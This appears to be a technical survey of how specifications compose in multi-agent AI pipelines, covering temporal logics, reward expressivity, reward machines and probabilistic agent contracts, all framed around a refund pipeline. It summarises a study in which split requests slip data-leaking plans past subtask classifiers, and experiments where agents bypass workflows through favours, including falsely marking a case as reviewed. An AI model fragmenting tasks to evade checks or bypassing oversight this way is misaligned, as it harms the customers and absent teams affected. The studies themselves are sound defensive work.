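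A correct composed specification must require that there is one set of runs satisfying the intake agent's formula and another satisfying the payments agent's, and that the pipeline's visible runs are exactly those obtained by matching a run from each set. HyperLTL can quantify over single runs but not over sets of them. Like LTL, it also cannot count, according to *Realizing Omega-regular Hyperproperties* (2021). The alternating flag from the section on temporal logic therefore proves that HyperLTL is not closed under composition either.

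HyperQPTL adds quantifiers over hidden propositions, whose values all runs share. This is enough for the alternating flag, which has the same value at a given step of every run. A hidden flag that records whether there was an alert differs between runs, so it needs separate values. The variant HyperQPTL⁺ lets a hidden proposition take separate values in each run, and *The Complexity of HyperQPTL* (2024) proves that this variant is as expressive as HyperLTL with quantifiers over sets of runs. Either language can therefore state the composed specification above. Both languages are closed under composition because the same construction still works when the component specifications themselves use such quantifiers.

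This expressive power makes it harder to check whether a specification can be satisfied. Chalupa and colleagues prove that an algorithm can check this when "there is a run" comes before "for all runs", but the order is reversed in GNI.

The properties that McLean's framework can express are not even closed under "and". The framework describes each property by a "type", which specifies how to combine parts of two runs into a third. Halpern and Petride show that a type can express GNI, but no single type can express GNI together with its mirror image, which prevents public inputs from being inferred from secret events.

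### A plan that breaks policy although every step passes

In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied how business data can leave a system when one language model divides a request into subtasks for other agents. They used 14 scenarios from finance, information security and human resources, each with a policy rule, such as a ban on sending customers' personal data to an outside service without approval. The requests sounded routine, but the researchers had instructed the same language model to write them so that they would produce a violation. In 10 of the 14 scenarios (71%), the resulting plan broke the policy, although the two classifiers that could block subtasks passed all 42 of them.

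The paper's abstract says that the subtasks passed six families of classifiers. This is too strong, because one of the four classifiers that could not block requests flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, and another flagged 11 of the 14 whole plans. But these two were of little use because they also flagged many harmless requests.

Ahad and colleagues propose checking the whole plan before any agent starts work. A language model reads the plan and must cite the policy clause the plan breaks, and four fixed rules track data between subtasks. Together these checks caught all 10 violations and flagged none of 8 harmless plans. But a plan counted as a violation only if this same language model had judged it unsafe, so the model's perfect score was guaranteed. The fixed rules played no part in that definition and caught 9 of the 10, which is better evidence for checking whole plans.

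With 14 scenarios, a 95% confidence interval for the 71% runs from about 45% to 88%. The scenarios were written to cause violations, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary requests, and prompted models only simulated the agents' work. Ahad and colleagues also claim to prove that no better classifier for single subtasks could close the gap, but their proof treats a subtask as safe because the existing classifiers passed it. When they asked another language model to look for violations within single steps, it reported at least one in each of the 14 plans.

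These were also failures of preservation. Each violation is visible in a single plan, unlike a breach of GNI, so a Datalog provenance rule could express the policy.

### Security labels across several agents

FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) and CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) are information-flow control systems for AI agents. They label data by how secret or trustworthy it is and use the labels to restrict what may happen to it. According to Ahad and colleagues, both act when a step is about to run, which is too late to judge the whole plan. Their study tested neither system, and the objection isn't decisive, because a check at the last step can still stop customer data from leaving if the data keeps its label through every subtask.

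A label check covers only one run, so it can't be equivalent to noninterference, but it can be sufficient for it. Suppose every event has a label at least as secret as the labels of everything that influenced it, and the customer sees only events labelled "public". Then no event the customer sees can be traced back to a fraud alert. This holds for any number of agents, with or without feedback, as long as every internal message carries its label. If the intake agent passes on a case note as plain text and the payments agent treats it as public, the guarantee fails. Running FIDES or CaMeL separately inside each agent would therefore not protect the pipeline unless the agents also passed labels to each other.

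The labels also have to account for what an agent doesn't do, since silence can reveal a secret. Established information-flow tools for ordinary programs, such as Jif and FlowCaml, enforce a condition that ignores what an observer learns when a program stops making progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld proved in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can each satisfy this condition and yet be insecure when they run in parallel and both keep getting turns.

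For example, suppose the payments agent never answers when there is an alert. The condition allows this because it makes an exception for an agent that has stopped. But if a second agent keeps telling the customer "still waiting", the pipeline as a whole never stops, so the exception no longer applies. A customer who eventually gets an answer can tell that there was no alert. The shop can prevent this leak by having the payments agent always answer by a fixed deadline, with a reply that doesn't depend on the alert.

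## Checking reward functions and reward models

The specification languages covered so far state directly which runs they permit. A *reward function* instead scores each action an agent takes, and the acceptable behaviors are those with the highest expected total score. Developers train many AI agents by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts an agent to raise this total, so the reward function serves as the specification for these agents.

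The standard model has a set of *states*. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a score and moves to another state, possibly at random. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected total of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where r is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later scores less weight. The reward function is *Markov* if each score depends only on the current state and action. (Some definitions add the next state.) An earlier event can then affect a score only if the current state records it.

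### Quoting in euros and paying in dollars

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which sets of acceptable policies a Markov reward can specify. Under their main definition, the reward must give all acceptable policies the same value and every other policy a lower one. They proved that no Markov reward can do this for some sets. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the derivation below applies it to the refund pipeline.

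Suppose the intake agent quotes the refund in euros or dollars and records the currency in the case note, and the payments agent then pays the refund. Each agent has a Markov reward. The intake agent scores 1 for either currency. The payments agent, whose state includes the note, scores 1 if it pays in the noted currency and 0 otherwise. With the note hidden, the composed specification is that the quoted and paid currencies match.

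The visible state at the second step is just "payment due", with no record of the quote. Let r1 be any score for the quote and r2 any score for the payment. Write V(ED) for the value of quoting in euros and paying in dollars, and so on:

V(EE) = r1(E) + γ r2(E)
V(DD) = r1(D) + γ r2(D)
V(ED) = r1(E) + γ r2(D)
V(DE) = r1(D) + γ r2(E)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

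V(EE) + V(DD) = V(ED) + V(DE).

If both matching pairs have the highest value M, the right-hand side is 2M. Neither mismatched pair can exceed M, so both must equal M and are also optimal. Therefore, no Markov reward on the visible states can specify matching currencies, and Markov rewards are not closed under hiding.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser definition, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. This doesn't help with currencies, because the left-hand side of the equation would have to be larger than the right, but it does help with the requirement "at most one of the two agents skips its fraud check". If the three acceptable combinations tie, skipping both checks ties with them. A score of 1 for each completed check instead puts all three above skipping both. But an agent trained on this score learns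 to always do its check, even when the requirement allows it to skip.

### Testing a requirement against Markov rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a condition that a designer can check by hand. If "optimal" means optimal from every state, a Markov reward can specify a set of policies if and only if the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from a fixed list of permitted actions for each state. In the currency example, both lists would have to contain euros and dollars, so they would also permit mismatches. A quick test is to swap the actions of two acceptable policies in one state. If either resulting policy is unacceptable, no Markov reward specifies the requirement.

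The same condition rules out requirements to act at random. Suppose the shop wants the payments agent to audit one refund in ten, chosen at random. If auditing and not auditing are both on the list, then always auditing and never auditing are also optimal.

For a finite model of the pipeline, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. It does the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. A linear program then searches for scores that make the acceptable policies equal and put the others at least ε below them, with ε as large as possible. For the currencies, adding the constraints for the two mismatches gives ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm correctly reports that no suitable reward exists. The algorithm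 runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and of the list of acceptable policies, if scores can be any real numbers.

Abel and colleagues ran this algorithm on random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not typical requirements, but the trend suggests that requirements that allow several different conventions, such as either of two currencies, are the most likely to have no Markov reward.

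### Repairing the reward with memory

One repair is to include the quoted currency in the state, which splits "payment due" into "payment due, quoted in euros" and "payment due, quoted in dollars". The second score can then depend on both choices, so the equation above no longer holds, and a score of 1 when the currencies match specifies the requirement. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise reports that a simple construction of new states resolves this kind of counterexample.

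The other repair is a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that reads events and outputs scores. For the currencies, it needs three states before payment: "no quote yet", "euros" and "dollars". The quote moves the machine to the state for the quoted currency, and the payment scores 1 if it is in that currency. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes such a machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

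A reward machine can express the requirement even if the payments agent never sees the quote, but the agents must still settle on one currency or communicate. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), adding the machine's state to the agent's observations restores the Markov property, so the second repair reduces to the first.

*Reward Machines* (2020) explains that a reward machine with one state can give any Markov reward, and that with more states, the score can also depend on which of finitely many regular expressions describes the history. A reward machine can therefore reward an even number of payments, which LTL cannot express, but it cannot reward having as many payments as notes, because that property is not regular. Standard reward machines also output fixed numbers, so they can't represent noisy scores, such as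 those of a language model that grades the same payment differently each time. Stochastic reward machines remove this restriction.

### Dividing a reward machine between agents

A team can write one reward machine for the whole pipeline and derive a smaller one for each agent. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this for machines that give a score of 1 when the team completes its task. The designer lists the events each agent can observe. The method then merges any two machine states connected by an event the agent can't observe, and merges further states where necessary so that each event in a given state still leads to only one next state.

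A program checks the division by running the local machines side by side and testing whether their combined behavior matches the original's. If it does, the team's task is complete exactly when every local task is. Two agents that each complete their local task with probability 0.9 then complete the team's task with probability between 0.8 and 0.9.

The currency machine fails this check if the payments agent observes only payments. The agent's local machine then merges "no quote yet", "euros" and "dollars" into one state, from which either payment completes the task. The intake agent's machine accepts either quote, so the two machines together accept a payment in a different currency from the quote. Neary and colleagues advise giving agents access to more events when the check fails. If the payments agent also observes the quote, its local machine is the same as the original machine, and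 the check succeeds.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) points out, however, that when agents depend heavily on each other, each agent's local reward machine can be nearly as large as the team's machine, which grows rapidly with the number of agents. Dividing the team's machine saves the most work when the agents need to coordinate at only a few points.

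In Neary and colleagues' experiments, agents on a 10-by-10 grid had to meet or press buttons for each other. Each agent trained alone, with simulated signals in place of its teammates' real ones. With ten agents, this method learned to complete the meeting task, while two other decentralised methods did not. With two agents, one of those other methods did slightly better than this one. A single central policy for three agents would have needed about two billion stored values.

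### Several goals, risk, and keeping options open

The currency equation holds because a policy's value is the sum of each state-action pair's score multiplied by its expected discounted number of visits. Skalse and Abate use the same fact to find further limits. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the optimal ones, because training often stops before it reaches an optimal policy. A reward that fails this demanding standard may still have the right optimum.

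Their first result is that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Suppose the intake agent is scored on accuracy and the payments agent on speed, and the shop judges the pipeline by the lower score. The available policies include one that scores 4 on both, one that scores 10 and 0, and one that scores 0 and 10. The shop prefers the first, so weights w1 and w2 would have to make 4w1 + 4w2 greater than both 10w1 and 10w2. Adding the two inequalities gives 8(w1 + w2) > 10(w1 + w2), so w1 + w2 must be negative. But then a policy that scored 5 on both would rank below the one that scores 4 on both, even though the shop would prefer it.

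"Keep fraud losses below a limit, then maximise speed" and "accuracy first, speed only to break ties" also fail, except in degenerate cases.

Keeping the rewards separate can be a repair. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several Markov rewards together can specify every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, where a policy is acceptable if its total on each reward reaches a given minimum. In the currency example, suppose one reward gives a point for quoting in dollars and a point for paying in euros, and the other gives a point for quoting in euros and a point for paying in dollars. Ignoring the discount, both matching pairs score 1 on each reward, while each mismatch scores 0 on one of them, so requiring at least 1 on each specifies matching. This works only for deterministic policies. Two agents that each toss a coin also average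 1 on both rewards, yet they mismatch half the time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so this repair suits them poorly.

Skalse and Abate's second result concerns risk. A shop may prefer a pipeline that reliably saves 5 dollars per case to one that saves 11 dollars half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second saves more on average. Economists model this preference by applying a curve to the total, so that each further dollar counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can have a total that equals the curved total of the first on every conceivable run. Such a reward can exist when the state shows the whole history, but it is specific to that environment.

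The third result is about requirements on what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as "the shop must always be able to cancel the refund". In any one environment, some Markov reward gives the right ranking, but no single reward does so in all environments unless the requirement is trivial. LTL doesn't help, since it describes only what happens in a run.

This matters for pipelines because each agent's environment includes the other agents. If a new intake agent sends refunds to the bank immediately, that changes which states the shop can still cancel from, and the payments agent's old reward may be wrong. In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that an ordinary requirement can have a suitable Markov reward in each of two environments but none that works in both. If the designer can list the possible environments, the algorithm from Abel and colleagues can be extended to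 find a common reward when one exists.

Specialised training methods exist for some objectives in each of the three classes, so an agent may be able to learn a requirement even if no Markov reward can express it.

### Comparing ways to state an objective

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The table shows six of the 17.

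| Objective | What it ranks policies by | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted total | Matching currencies above mismatches |
| Regularised reward | The same, plus a term for the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions | Matching currencies above mismatches |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted total, with finite memory | All policies that eventually close a case equal, however slow, and above one that never does |
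| LTL | Probability that a formula is true | Three deterministic policies in first, second and third place when nothing is random |
| Limit average reward | Average score per step in the long run | Policies that differ only early in a run |
| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of the expected total | All policies that might take each of three actions equal, and above those that never take one of them |

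Every objective in the table except the plain Markov reward can express some ranking that none of the others can. The objectives therefore cannot all be ordered from least to most expressive, although reward machines, regularised rewards and outer nonlinear rewards can each express everything that Markov rewards can.

One outer nonlinear reward for matching currencies scores euros as +1 and dollars as −1, then takes the absolute value of the expected total. Ignoring the discount, both matching pairs get 2 and both mismatches get 0. But if the intake agent picks a currency at random and the payments agent always follows it, the expected total is 0, so a pipeline that always matches ranks no higher than one that never does. Taking the absolute value of each run's total before averaging avoids this problem. Subramani and colleagues prove that this "inner" version, if any function can replace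 the absolute value, can express any objective that assigns a number to each run and averages the results.

The most expressive objectives may be impractical. One of them applies a function to the values of several Markov rewards, and it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressive power. With 100 states and 5 actions, that makes 50,000 rewards. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no objective at the top of their ordering is tractable to optimise in general, but they did not study the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. Reward machines are a reasonable compromise because standard training algorithms work with them once the agent observes the machine's state, although this multiplies the number of states.

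The comparison also assumes that agents choose actions from the current state alone. Agents that respond to a whole transcript can behave in more ways. The proofs that one objective can't express another's rankings still apply to these agents, but some of the results showing that one objective can express another's rankings no longer hold. For example, some objectives near the top of the ordering can't express everything that reward machines can.

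### What a learned reward model has to read

Developers often can't write down a reward function, so they train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts the score people would give. Subramani and colleagues note that many such models map a single step to a number, which assumes that a Markov reward can express the task.

For a language model, the state can be the whole transcript so far. A reward model that reads a transcript containing both the quote and the payment is then Markov, and it can reserve high scores for cases where the two match. But in a pipeline, each agent usually has its own transcript. If one reward model scores the quote and another scores the payment without the quote in its input, the total is again r1 + r2, and the currency proof applies unchanged, however much data the developers use to train the two models.

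A designer can check for this by taking two good recorded runs of cases that differ only in currency and swapping their payments. Separate reward models give the two altered runs the same combined total as the originals. If human reviewers reject the altered runs, at least one reward model needs more input, and further training on the same inputs won't fix the problem.

There appears to be no closure theorem specifically for learned reward models. The results for Markov rewards apply to these models only when it is clear what inputs each one takes and how the training method combines their scores.

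### Rewards for teams of language models

A single score for the whole team can express the requirement that the currencies match, but it doesn't show which agent should have acted differently. Separate scores give each agent clearer feedback but can't express that requirement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how researchers deal with this. Among 84 selected works, 23 attach rewards or credit to individual agents, 10 to roles and only 2 to messages. Only one of those 2 estimates how the outcome would have differed without a given message. The selection isn't representative, but it suggests that few training methods focus on how the two agents' choices interact. Teams can also be large. Moonshot AI reports training its Kimi K2.5 system to coordinate up to 100 sub-agents.

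*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that agents' rewards often conflict and recommends adjusting each one towards the system's goal. In the currency example, the adjustment must depend on both choices unless the shop settles for one currency. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) adds that hand-tuned weights between individual and collective goals often fail when the mix of agents changes. This is a practical counterpart to Abel and colleagues' result about multiple environments.

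Agents can also do harm together without any reward for cooperating. In the experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents with separate objectives often did each other favours. Each action was permitted, but together they bypassed the intended workflow, and some harmed absent teams. In the refund pipeline, the intake agent might mark a case as reviewed because the payments agent asked, and the fraud team would never see it. Rules that confined agents to their own tasks worked better than rules that only redirected requests. Penalties for harm and feedback about consequences also reduced harmful favours without ending cooperation.

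These experiments show the behaviour but do not show that a limit on what rewards can express causes it. A reward that included the absent team's interests might have prevented some of the harm, if whoever computed it could see the effects on that team.

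## Checking guarantees stated as probabilities

Language models' outputs are partly random, so a team can often guarantee only that an agent complies with its specification in, say, 90% of cases. Two such guarantees don't determine the pipeline's compliance rate, because they leave open how often both agents fail on the same case.

### Two agents at 90%

Suppose the intake agent and the payments agent each comply in 90% of cases, and let q be the probability that both fail on the same case. At least one of them fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − q, so

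P(both comply) = 0.80 + q.

The value of q can range from 0 to 0.10. If the agents never fail together, the pipeline works in 80% of cases, and if they always fail together, it works in 90%. If their failures are independent, q is 0.01 and the pipeline works in 81% of cases.

For redundant agents, q is the risk itself. Suppose two agents check each claim for fraud, each misses 10% of fraudulent claims, and the shop loses money only when both miss one. If their misses are independent, 1% of fraudulent claims get through. The figure can be as high as 10% if both agents miss the same claims, because the second agent then catches nothing that the first misses.

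Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the general bounds, which go back to Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding. For m components that comply with probabilities p1, …, pm,

max(0, p1 + … + pm − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all comply) ≤ min(p1, …, pm).

Replacing each p with 1 − p gives the bounds on the probability that all agents fail. Both bounds are the tightest possible without further information. For four agents at 0.75, the lower bound on the probability that all succeed is 3 − 3 = 0. In 100 cases, each agent could fail on a different 25, leaving no case where all four succeed. For m agents, this lower bound is zero whenever their average reliability is at most 1 − 1/m, so it is also zero for ten agents at 90%.

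Guarantees of the form "at least p" compose in a simple chain. If two agents each comply with probability at least 0.9, the strongest guarantee that follows is that both comply with probability at least 0.80. With a third such agent, the guarantee that all comply falls to 0.70. But composing step by step loses information when an agent counts towards the result more than once. Suppose three fraud checkers, each right in 90% of cases, decide by majority. Any two are both right in at least 80% of cases, and these pair figures alone guarantee only that the majority is right in at least 80%. Counting errors gives a better bound. The checkers make 30 errors per 100 cases between them, and the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, so it is right in at least 85% of cases, which is still a weaker guarantee than the 90% for a single checker.

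### What an Agent Behavioral Contract promises

The most detailed attempt to put such figures into specifications for AI agents comes from Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*. It adds probabilities to the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier. A contract has four parts:

- *Preconditions* must hold before the agent starts. For example, the customer's message must contain an order number.
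- *Invariants* are conditions on the agent's state at every step, such as "no card number appears in the output".
- *Governance policies* limit the agent's actions, for example with a cap on spending.
- *Recovery mechanisms* are corrective actions for the agent to take after it breaks certain rules.

Each invariant or governance policy is either hard or soft. A single violation of a hard one breaches the contract, but an agent may briefly violate a soft one if it recovers.

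An agent satisfies the contract with probability p, deviation δ and recovery window k if, in sessions that start with the preconditions met, two conditions each hold with probability at least p. First, the agent obeys every hard rule at every step. Second, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps. With ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule at any time, but if it breaks two, it must be obeying at least one of them again within three steps.

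The probability of completing a session without a violation falls as the session gets longer. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations in time, at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95% of sessions contain no lasting violation. Bhardwaj presents this as a rise from 37% to 95%, but the first figure covers only sessions with no violations, while the second also includes sessions in which every violation was repaired. The second figure is relevant only to soft rules, since no recovery can undo a hard violation.

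### Composing two contracts

Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which an agent A can hand its work to an agent B:

1. A's output has a type that B accepts.
2. Whatever A's invariants guarantee at the end of its work, together with a condition on the handoff, implies B's preconditions.
3. A's governance policies permit no action that B's forbid.
4. If A has to recover from a violation, the resulting state still satisfies B's preconditions.

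If agents always satisfy their contracts, these conditions are enough for the pair to satisfy a composed contract, which joins both agents' rules and the handoff condition with "and". The composed contract still mentions the handoff, so it avoids the difficulties of hiding. The third condition rules out some sensible divisions of duties. For example, it fails if the intake agent may email customers and the payments agent may not.

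For agents that satisfy their contracts only with some probability, Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition: once B has received a valid handoff, its chance of complying doesn't depend on what happened inside A. With ph for the probability of a valid handoff, the bound is then

P(the pair complies) ≥ pA × pB × ph.

The permitted deviations add up, so the pair's δ is at most δA + δB plus any deviation from the handoff. In Bhardwaj's example, five agents comply with probability 0.95 each and four handoffs succeed with probability 0.98 each, so the chain complies with probability at least 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71. If these nine figures are overall success rates, the bound without independence is 1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.67. Assuming independence therefore makes little difference to a short chain of reliable agents, but it matters much more when agents are less reliable or check each other.

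Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models to test the contracts, but did not test the fifth condition.

### How often two copies of a model fail together

The second paper, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, tested it in August 2026 on 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking transaction limits. In each task, one agent handed its work to another, and each had to satisfy its own contract. Ordinary code scored every result, so no language model's judgement could create a correlation. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second agent ran Mistral Small, Ministral 8B (a smaller model from the same vendor) or Gemma 3 12B (a model from another vendor), with 6,000 tasks for each.

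| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

When the two agents were copies of one model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of these (90.0%). If the failures had been independent, that share would have been about 24%.

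The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails with its odds when the first complies, and equals 1 if the two fail independently. Changing the second agent's model reduced the association in this test and in two smaller tests with other arrangements of agents. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable difference. The interval for the further change in the log odds ratio included zero, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted a decrease.

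The share of shared failures is misleading here. It was even lower with the same vendor than with a different one, but Ministral 8B is a weaker model and failed alone on 757 missions, which lowers the share without making its failures any more independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing this. The measure they had registered in advance also shows less association with a different vendor's model than with the same model.

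The null result doesn't prove that vendors are irrelevant, because the test used only one replacement model from each vendor. The replacements differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as origin. A designer can conclude that a different model is better than a second copy, but not that two models from one vendor are as good as two from different vendors.

Some of the 90% may come from the handoff, since a bad note from the first agent makes the second one's work harder. But in a smaller test where three agents worked on the same missions without seeing each other's output, two copies of Mistral Small still shared 83% to 85% of their failures. That share barely changed when the experimenters replaced the third agent's model, as expected if the pair's shared model caused the overlap. Some missions may also be hard for any model, which would help explain why even models from different vendors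 had an odds ratio of 107.

Other work suggests that the size of the effect varies. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that errors often correlate more strongly among agents from the same model family. The correlations often grew when agents worked in a chain or debated, and were much stronger on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, than on three other benchmarks. The 90% figure applies to one kind of task and a mid-sized open model, so a designer should measure the overlap for their own agents.

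### Which way the product errs

Multiplying probabilities errs in opposite directions for chains and for redundant agents. For two agents, let c be the covariance of their successes, which is positive when they tend to succeed and fail together. Then

P(both comply) = p1 p2 + c;
P(both fail) = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) + c.

A chain needs both agents to comply, so a positive c makes it more reliable than the product suggests. A redundant pair lets an error through when both fail, so a positive c makes it less reliable. The figures for two copies of Mistral Small show both errors:

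| Outcome | Predicted by independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents complied | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both agents failed | 14.6% | 36.3% |

The same covariance of 21.6 percentage points accounts for both differences. A shop that multiplied the agents' success probabilities would have badly underestimated the reliability of a chain. If the agents had been redundant checkers with the same failures, multiplying their failure probabilities would have led the shop to expect fewer than half as many undetected errors as it got.

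In the first paper, Bhardwaj warns that the product becomes optimistic when agents share a model, but for a two-agent chain it becomes pessimistic. The second paper proves the correct direction, but still calls the product "anti-conservative" in one of its registered hypotheses, which predicts that the chain will do better than the product.

For longer chains, the product of the agents' individual compliance probabilities is a lower bound on the probability that they all comply if each agent's compliance is positively correlated with the joint compliance of all the agents after it. Checking correlations between pairs of agents isn't enough. Suppose two agents each comply half the time, independently, and a third complies exactly when one of them does and the other doesn't. Any two of the three are independent, but all three never comply together, even though the product of their probabilities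 is one in eight.

The failure rate of a majority vote also depends on more than the correlations between pairs of agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three copies of a model that each comply with probability 0.61. If the failures were independent, the majority would fail in 34% of cases, compared with 39% for a single agent. With the measured correlation between pairs, one plausible joint distribution gives about 37%, which removes more than half of the benefit. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models the same risk with a parameter for failures that have a common cause. Under its model, most system failures in one group of tasks occur because two weaker agents fail on the same request and outvote the strongest.

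In a chain, a designer can avoid assuming independence by measuring the second agent only on cases where the first complied. In the test with two copies of Mistral Small, the first agent complied in 60.6% of missions, and the second complied in 98.6% of those. Multiplying these figures gives the observed 59.7% of missions in which both complied. The 98.6% figure applies only to this pair. In a further test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, Mistral Small failed on only 5.9% of missions, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to the cleaner input it received.

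### A floor from joint measurements

If nobody has measured the whole pipeline, tests of smaller groups of agents can still raise the guaranteed floor. Suppose three agents each comply in 60% of cases. These rates alone give a floor of zero for all three complying together. Suppose tests also show that each pair complies together in 46.5% of cases. The cases where agents 1 and 2 both comply, and those where agents 1 and 3 both comply, all lie within the 60% where agent 1 complies. The two groups must therefore overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of cases, and all three agents comply in the overlap.

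Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum subject to linear constraints. With m agents there are 2ᵐ patterns of success and failure, and the unknowns are the probabilities of these patterns, which are never negative and add up to 1. For every group of agents tested together, the total probability of the patterns in which the whole group complies must lie within the measured confidence interval. The program finds the lowest probability that all m agents comply, subject to these constraints.

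The method sets the intervals so that all of them are correct at once with probability at least 95%. When they are, the true distribution is one of the candidates, so the lowest value among the candidates can't exceed the true one. The missions must be independent, but the agents' failures can be related in any way.

In a test of four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions, the program first used the success rate of each agent and the joint success rate of each pair, ten measurements in all. These gave a floor of 0.2455. Adding the joint success rates of the four groups of three raised the floor to 0.4116. All four agents actually complied in 53.3% of missions.

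Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of missions. If the 14 measured rates were exact, the answer would lie between 52.7% and 53.4%. In this experiment, a simple count would have given a better bound than the program because all four agents worked on the same missions. The usual exact 95% lower bound for the observed rate is about 50%. The program is useful when teams have tested groups of agents together but nobody has run all the agents on the same cases.

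Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead can give false confidence. For three agents with the rates above, a common model based on the normal distribution predicts that all comply in 39% of cases. Another distribution has exactly the same individual and pair rates, but all three comply in only 33% of cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated data from the second distribution and calculated a 95% lower bound from the fitted model. The bound was at or below the true value in 36% of runs with 250 missions but in only 1% of runs with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

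The number of patterns in the linear program doubles with each agent, so the program is too large to solve for 50 agents. The floor applies only to the task mix, model versions and agent arrangement used in the tests, so a team has to measure again after a model upgrade.

### Markov chains with intervals and with polynomials

The success rates of individual agents don't determine their joint behaviour, but the joint success rates of all possible groups of agents do. Research on *Markov chains* contains a formal version of this move to a richer specification language. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. An *interval Markov chain* specifies a permitted range for each of these probabilities.

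Intervals can't describe even the two agents from the start of this section. If each complies in exactly 90% of cases, the probability that both comply lies between 0.80 and 0.90. The other three outcomes (only the intake agent complies, only the payments agent does, or neither) each have a probability between 0 and 0.10. But these intervals also permit the probabilities 0.90, 0.10, 0 and 0, which would mean that the intake agent always complies. Narrower intervals would exclude some of the true possibilities. Linear equations solve the problem:

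P(both comply) + P(only the intake agent complies) = 0.90;
P(both comply) + P(only the payments agent complies) = 0.90.

This way of combining specifications, called *conjunction*, requires both to hold but does not specify how the agents' outcomes are related. *New Results for Constraint Markov Chains* proves that interval Markov chains are not closed under conjunction. Constraint Markov chains replace the intervals with more general constraints. The paper *Constraint Markov Chains* states that linear constraints are enough for closure under conjunction.

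*Parallel composition* treats the agents as independent, and linear constraints are not enough for it. Pedersen (2011), in *Specification theories for probabilistic systems*, explains that the probabilities of the two components then have to be multiplied. Suppose the intake agent flags a claim with some probability between 0 and 1/2, and the payments agent independently pays by voucher with some probability between 0 and 1/2. Two of the permitted combinations are:

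- The intake agent flags half the claims, and the payments agent never uses vouchers.
- The intake agent never flags a claim, and the payments agent uses vouchers for half of them.

Averaging the two gives a flag alone in 1/4 of cases, a voucher alone in 1/4, neither in 1/2 and both in none. Independent agents can't behave like this, because if each acts in 1/4 of cases, both must act in 1/16. But, as with the goodwill credits earlier, linear constraints joined by "and" that permit both combinations also permit their average. They therefore can't describe the pair exactly, and neither can intervals, which are a special case. The missing constraint multiplies probabilities:

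P(both) × P(neither) = P(flag alone) × P(voucher alone).

This equation and the two limits of 1/2 together form the exact composed specification. Pedersen reports that polynomial constraints, which allow such products, are closed under parallel composition. However, checking is harder, since deciding whether one such specification refines another takes exponential time.

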